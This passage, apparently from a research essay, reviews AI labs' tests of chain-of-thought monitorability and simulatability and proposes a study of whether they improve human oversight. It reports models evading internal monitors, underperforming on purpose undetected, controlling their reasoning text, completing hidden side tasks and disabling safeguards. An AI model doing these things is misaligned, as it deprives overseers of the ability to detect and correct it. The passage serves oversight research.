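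OpenAI also ran adversarial tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection. Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors and could underperform on purpose without being detected. It also followed instructions about the form of its chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase letters, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 61 percent of the time and Sol 16 percent. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task requires, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

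OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra emphasizes that these findings come largely from adversarial tests and that Astra respects restrictions better than its predecessor. But the standard tests, which included no instruction to evade, also showed a decline. And the evidence of better behavior comes partly from monitors. In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have caught Astra's misbehavior less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely, because the flagged actions included visible ones such as disabling a safeguard, but the counts alone can't rule it out.

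Anthropic's practice has changed more. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 included a hint-based test of reasoning faithfulness. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the company had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithfulness, because the older tests relied on misbehavior it no longer regularly saw in its models. A hint test does stop working if hints no longer change a model's answers, but OpenAI's health questions show that some interventions still influence a current model.

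Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to use general simulatability tests to assess how well their models can be monitored. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on reasoning faithfulness or simulatability, but it has one on how well the model can control its chain of thought. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at this and at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and considers these results weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's section on monitorability doesn't include a general simulatability test either, although its intervention tests are closely related.

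A developer who needs to know whether a monitor will notice an agent disabling a safeguard learns more from testing that case than from a general simulatability test. But targeted tests cover only the behaviors someone thought to include. A general test could reveal that a model's stated reasons are unreliable in an area nobody had suspected, as Mayne and colleagues' driving dilemmas did. Its results would still need a breakdown by subject, because a good average can hide explanations that mislead every judge.

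### Whether higher scores improve oversight

Even on the right questions, a better score matters to an overseer only if it leads to better decisions. Chen and colleagues did not test whether higher simulatability helps with specific uses, such as finding faults in a model, and left that to later work. A search found no study linking higher scores to better detection of problems or better decisions by overseers.

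Research on people who supervise AI agents suggests that the link may be weak. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect that caused no visible failure, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct their confidence. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper treats the effect as suggestive, but it fits the idea that people's attention fades quickly when an agent seems to be doing well.

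A simulatability test doesn't measure this kind of attention. It requires the judge to make a prediction about a specific new case, while an overseer may skim the reasoning and approve the result. An explanation could score well because it contains the necessary information, yet fail to help an overseer who isn't looking for it. It could even make oversight worse by reassuring them. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised confidence much more than accuracy.

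A researcher could test the link between simulatability and oversight directly by giving overseers work from two versions of a model, one trained for simulatability and one not. Both versions would do the same tasks and make the same mistakes, some of them caused by influences the researcher had planted. Overseers would decide whether to accept each result, without being told which influence to look for or asked to predict anything. The researcher would then compare how many bad results they accepted and how many good ones they rejected for each version.

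If training raised the share of bad results that overseers caught from 30 to 50 percent, the study would need about 93 bad results in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If one result in ten were bad, overseers would have to review about 930 results in each condition. At the rate of serious flags in OpenAI's coding tasks, they would have to review almost 150,000, so a practical study must make bad results much more common than they are in ordinary use. Overseers who see a bad result in every tenth case will probably stay more alert than those who almost never see one, so the study could overstate how much improved explanations help in practice.
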